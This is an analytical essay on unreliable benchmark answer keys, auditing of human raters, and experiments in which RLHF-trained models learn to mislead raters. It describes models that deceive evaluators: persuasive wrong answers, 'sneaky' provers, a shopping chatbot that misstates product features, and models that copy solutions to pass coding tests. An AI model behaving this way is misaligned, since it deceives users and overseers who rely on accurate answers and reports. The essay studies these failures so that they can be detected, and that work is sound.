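Even expert answer keys can contain many mistakes. Specialist mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, published on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of those errors may be in a problem's wording, so the share of wrong answers could be lower.

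Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Pro gives models tasks from real software projects and runs tests to check whether their code works. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes some of these as too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Some tests, for example, required a piece of code to have a particular name that the task description never gave.

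One of OpenAI's attempts at a reliable answer key had already failed. In August 2024, it published the benchmark SWE-bench Verified to fix faults in an earlier set of tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI advised developers to stop using it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, partly because models had been trained on the older tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro within months.

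Checking an answer key thoroughly takes a lot of work. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that AI agents first investigated the tasks, and five experienced engineers then independently reviewed each flagged task. People were more likely than the agents to find faults, identifying tests that covered too little of the required behaviour in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

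A faulty test can reject good code or accept bad code. NeuronFeed also reports that pass rates on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If these figures cover the same tasks and 30% of them are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because the other tasks make up only 70% of the total. Some tests may be too lenient, and The Decoder reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' records instead of working them out.

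### What a 10% error rate does to feedback

These benchmarks deliberately include difficult problems, so a key for ordinary rating work would probably have fewer errors. But even a key that is wrong 10% of the time can mislead raters. In the 1,000-answer example, the rater approves 720 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. Suppose auditors check all 840, and each verdict independently has a 10% chance of being mistaken. They will report 108 of the wrong answers as false approvals, but also 72 of the correct ones, so 40% of the 180 reports the rater receives will be mistaken.

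In general, if a share q of approvals is false and a share e of verdicts is mistaken, auditors will report a share

r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

as false. When e equals q, half of the reports of false approvals are mistaken. Good raters suffer most from an unreliable key, because they make fewer real errors for it to find. If only 5% of a rater's approvals were false, 68% of the reports would be mistaken.

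The errors in the key also obscure the lesson about truncated quotations in that example.

| Approvals | Actually false | Reported as false |
|---|---|---|
| With the truncated quotation | 69% | 65% |
| Without it | 4% | 13% |
| All | 14% | 21% |

False approvals are about 16 times as common among answers with the quotation as among those without it, but the reports show a ratio of only about five. Raters receive too much criticism of their approvals overall and less help identifying which ones deserve it. Both problems make a blanket discount more likely.

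A developer who knows the error rate can correct the total by rearranging the formula to q = (r − e)/(1 − 2e), which converts the reported 21.4% to the true 14.3%. But the developer still can't tell which of the 180 reports are mistaken, so a rater who studies an answer to find out what was wrong with it may be looking for a fault that isn't there.

Checking the reported errors a second time is more useful. Another auditor with the same error rate could independently review the 180 reports, and the rater could be told only about the approvals that both auditors consider false. The rater would then receive about 104 reports, of which 7% would be mistaken. The developer would pay for 180 further checks instead of 840, but about 23 false approvals would go unreported instead of 12.

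This remedy relies on the auditors making unrelated mistakes. Three auditors who are each right 90% of the time will reach a correct majority verdict 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but not if the same truncated quotation misleads all three. Auditors who can read the full source, or who don't see the model's argument, are less likely to share the raters' mistakes.

### Which questions get audited

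Auditors can check only questions whose answers they can establish at an acceptable cost, and raters often need the least help with those questions. Liu and colleagues explicitly recommend selecting such questions as gold items, because if reasonable people disagree about the right answer, an unexpected response doesn't show carelessness. Their method selects the pairs of responses for which a reward model predicts people's preference with the most certainty. On most of the datasets they tested, the model's predictions for the most certain tenth of pairs matched human annotators' choices more than 90% of the time.

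That method is sensible for detecting careless annotators but poor at finding persuasive errors. A reward model predicts people's choices, including mistaken ones, so it may assign high confidence to a wrong answer that nearly everyone approves. If such an answer became a gold item without a separate check, a rater who correctly rejected it would be marked wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that experts review the selected questions, which would catch some of these cases.

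The choice of what to label can also exclude whole types of error. Jain and colleagues checked individual sentences instead of complete answers because reliable labels were easier to obtain for sentences. These checks can catch invented statistics, but they may miss an answer that omits important counterevidence even though every sentence is true. Jain and colleagues also expect expert labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and suggest that there may already be no good way to obtain them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

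Accurate feedback can mislead a rater if the audited answers aren't representative. Suppose 640 of the rater's 840 approvals were for answers to easy questions, 32 of them wrong, and the other 200 were for answers to hard questions, 88 of them wrong. If auditors check only the easy questions, the rater correctly learns that 95% of the audited approvals were right. But a rater who applies that figure to the hard questions will trust those answers too much, since 44% of them are wrong.

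More audits of easy questions would only make the rater more confident in the 95% figure. The Wikidata researchers avoided part of this problem by drawing their gold references at random from the full set. Random selection is harder to keep up when some questions take an expert days, because project staff may be tempted to skip the ones they can't answer quickly.

Auditing hard questions can still be worth the extra time. Suppose an easy audit takes five minutes and a hard one takes 50. In ten hours, an auditor could check 120 approvals on easy questions and find about six false ones, or check 12 approvals on hard questions and find about five. The errors on hard questions are more likely to show how a model's evidence misleads people who can't easily check it. The developer could share these cases with many raters, and should tell them how it chose the questions.

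## Training experiments: what models learn from raters with and without knowledge of outcomes

Unlike the AI advisers in the earlier experiments, a model trained on raters' approvals adapts to the raters. If they keep making the same mistake, training can make the answers that cause it more common.

### Raters before and after a model's training

Wen and colleagues were the first to measure this effect clearly, by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF. For reading questions, they trained one version with a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they automatically rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their task. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests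 per program.

The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience, and they worked within the three- and ten-minute limits described earlier. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Raters didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and no rater saw the same question twice.

| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
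|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters' approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programs, which the paper writes as percentages. In relative terms, raters became more than 50% more likely to approve a wrong answer. These figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increases can't come from a change in which questions it failed. Across all answers, approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved.

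Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. Some of its incorrect programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one case, a rater judged the trained model's program correct even though it passed only 27% of the full test set. The earlier version's program passed 58% of the full set but failed the rater's first test.

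Wen and colleagues do not describe giving raters any outcome feedback on individual judgments. Raters first completed ten practice items, and the researchers dropped people who performed badly, including those who agreed with whatever the model argued. The rest earned more for correct judgments, which gave them a reason to be accurate but no way to find out which approvals were wrong. The study therefore does not test whether audits would reduce the problem it measures.

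### How typical was the training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that errors in the training set-up produced much of the effect. The code for the reading task cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

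Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both the model and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to improve, but the other changes also affected the result.

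A forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that truncation is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source.

The critics did not repeat the human study, so the measured increases in false approvals still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce similar models. It also suggests a remedy, which is to let the reward model read the source so that it has a basis for rewarding correct answers over invented quotations. The critique affects the programming result less. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most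 of the effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in different tasks. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, while misleading language became more common in a simulated marketplace. On a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller and included paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, which a rater who checks individual facts could easily miss.

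### Rating advice after seeing the result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, changed the information available at the time of rating. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works as follows in an online shop:

1. A customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't.
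2. The customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, simulates the result. The television might arrive and turn out not to have 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator who knows the result compares the service with that of another shop.
5. Training uses these comparisons to make the preferred kind of service more likely.

In the version with immediate feedback, the evaluator skips step 3 and has to guess how the purchase will turn out. The two ratings can be written as

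immediate rating = expected benefit, given what the evaluator believes after the conversation

hindsight rating = expected benefit, given the result that the world model predicts.

Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer leaves with a benefit of 0. A dishonest one claims the cheapest television has it, and the customer buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement, for a benefit of −1. If the claim makes the evaluator 95% sure of a benefit of 1, the expected benefit is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90. An evaluator who rates immediately therefore scores the dishonest chatbot higher, by 0.90 to 0, while one who rates in hindsight scores the honest chatbot higher, by 0 to −1. A more convincing claim would raise the immediate rating further without changing what the customer receives.

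This protection depends on keeping the conversation out of the world model's prediction. Otherwise, the same sales talk could inflate the simulated result. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort a prediction its words can't affect. But training could still reward it for repeating the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts that a television has 8K resolution, the chatbot's false claim that it does will look true in hindsight.

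The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, an evaluator who sees N steps ahead misses at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in benefit between two pieces of advice. If γ is 0.9 and N is 20, this upper bound is 11%. If γ is 0.99 instead, it is 81%, so advice whose harm appears slowly could still receive a good rating.

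### What hindsight did for customers

Liang and colleagues scored each customer's true benefit, or utility, as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. For customers who bought a suitable product, utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. They put satisfaction ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives results for a small model, Llama-2-7b, trained in two ways. Online training scores new answers as the model produces them, while offline training uses a fixed set of comparisons.

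| Training and feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Online, immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Online, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Online, hindsight from a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Offline, immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Offline, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Customers were almost perfectly satisfied with a model trained on immediate feedback, but they would have been better off buying nothing than following its advice. Online training was more harmful than offline training, perhaps because it lets the model keep producing new answers that exploit the reward. Hindsight made the advice useful on average, but its utility of 0.18 was far below the maximum of 1. Most of the gain remained when the small model itself served as the world model, so the simulation did not have to be very accurate in this setting.

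The large language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customer and the evaluator during training, and was also the world model in the main experiments. To check the simulated feedback, the researchers asked 30 people to choose between two shops in each of ten scenarios. The majority's choice matched the model's every time. This is encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample. If the majority matched the model in only 80% of such scenarios, there would still be about a one in ten chance of ten matches in a row.

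Liang and colleagues then tested versions of another model, Llama-3-8b, with 200 people. Each person shopped in one of ten scenarios, using a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight feedback. They rated the service straight after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

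| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The differences after the outcome were large and statistically significant. However, each chatbot gave the same prepared replies to everyone in a given scenario, so the results depend on only ten examples of each chatbot's advice, even though 200 people took part.

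People's first impressions were also more informative with the hindsight-trained chatbot. Their immediate ratings of it correlated with true utility, but their ratings of the other chatbot showed no significant correlation. Each person took part only once, so the difference didn't come from people learning to judge better. Liang and colleagues prevented repeat participation because a bad experience might have biased people's view of chatbots. That was sensible for comparing the models, but it meant the study couldn't test whether experience makes people more discerning or just more suspicious.

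### Correcting a rating or teaching the rater

A developer can use an outcome to improve training either by correcting the rating of the answer that produced it or by showing it to the rater so that they judge the next answer better. Hindsight simulation takes the first approach. Its evaluator doesn't need to remember earlier conversations, because every rating comes with its own outcome.

Correction therefore requires an outcome for every rated answer, or a simulation good enough to replace it. In a shop, a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution. But simulating the outcome for a disputed question about a long document would require determining whether the answer was right, which is the auditor's task.

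Correcting only the audited ratings fixes few errors. In the 1,000-answer example, auditing 2% of the 840 approvals would check about 17 of them and find two or three of the 120 false ones, leaving the rest in the training data. Teaching raters from the audit results could prevent many more errors, because a rater who learned to spot the truncated quotation would avoid 90 false approvals in the next 1,000 answers. But the rater would have to learn the right lesson from very few results.

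If the rater learns only general suspicion, training may not improve at all. Reward models fitted to comparisons commonly use the formula

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the score of each answer. Lowering both scores by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged. Raters who trusted every answer equally less would therefore make the same choices and train the same model as before. With separate yes-or-no ratings, greater strictness does change the labels, but the answers that still pass will tend to be the most convincing ones, whether or not they are correct.

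A developer with ground truth for every answer could also bypass raters and reward correctness directly. When Wen and colleagues did this, accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under their other rewards. But they rewarded only the chosen answer to a reading question, and the explanations became so unconvincing that raters often said they were unsure.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found a stronger version of this side effect. They rewarded a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people with 45 seconds to check each one became slower and less accurate. Ground-truth rewards can thus improve a model's answers while making them harder for raters to judge.

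### When the judge and the model both learn

A limited search of 2025 and 2026 research found no experiment in which human raters received audits while a model kept training on their approvals. The closest experiments use AI systems as judges. In Kirchner and colleagues' main method, a small language model called the verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct, and a larger one called the prover learns to convince it.

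In each round, the verifier first trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The correctness of these solutions is known, and half are wrong. The prover then trains both as a "helpful" prover, which earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as a "sneaky" one, which earns rewards for wrong solutions that convince it. Both models start over in the next round, but the verifier's training data now includes the latest prover's solutions, including wrong ones meant to convince the verifier.

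Some verifiers became harder to fool. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, newly trained sneaky provers needed more and more training to find a weakness, though they still succeeded until the fourth round. When it was a hundredth of the size, after the initial round none succeeded within 8,000 training steps. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, and a much smaller one made training unstable. A judge that learns from ground truth can therefore keep up with a model that learns to deceive it, but not at every relative size.

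Early in training, the wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single slip in turning words into an equation. Over the rounds, people with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the sneaky test was a pilot with design flaws. If the result holds, an audited rater's accuracy on wrong answers could fall even while their skill improves, because the errors are getting harder to spot. A developer would need to retest raters on a fixed set of answers to distinguish harder errors from declining skill.

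*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) warns that a verifier may succeed by detecting a prover's "tell", a feature that happens to accompany wrong answers, instead of by checking the proof. To test for this, the researchers froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. In a similar test for raters, researchers would stop the audits, keep training the model on the raters' approvals, and measure whether the raters still caught its errors.

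Two more recent papers show why a judge needs current examples. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares predicted and real rewards for a model's proposals during training. A fixed predictor correctly judged whether a proposal was above or below its group's average 78% of the time after 16 steps, but only 43% of the time after 128. By then, 55% of the proposals it encouraged were below average. With the paper's own method, accuracy fell only from 68% to 62%. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports that an AI evaluator improved more when it trained on the current model's answers, and that further training on the original model's answers could make it worse. Human raters who learn from audits of an old model might likewise be prepared for errors that are no longer common.

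### What a model could exploit between audits

Human raters would get far less feedback than these AI judges. Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on 8,525 judgments. Auditing 2% of that many judgments would give a panel of 35 raters about 170 results, or roughly five each.

With so few results, the audits would miss many kinds of error, and training would favour any that raters still approved, even if the model had no information about the audits. If raters had learned to reject truncated quotations, they might still approve a paraphrase with the same omission, because it would contain no visible cut. If auditors skipped difficult questions, raters would keep their old habits on those questions, and the model could learn to give persuasive wrong answers mainly there. It could also drop a style that raters had come to associate with errors while still making the errors.

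Liang and colleagues give an example from a model trained with incomplete outcome feedback. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot claimed that only the $950 one did. The customer bought that one, and it did have adjustable racks. In this version of the training, the evaluator learned only about the product bought, so it could not tell that the chatbot's claim was false. Liang and colleagues' fuller version of hindsight would also have shown the evaluator the $770 alternative.
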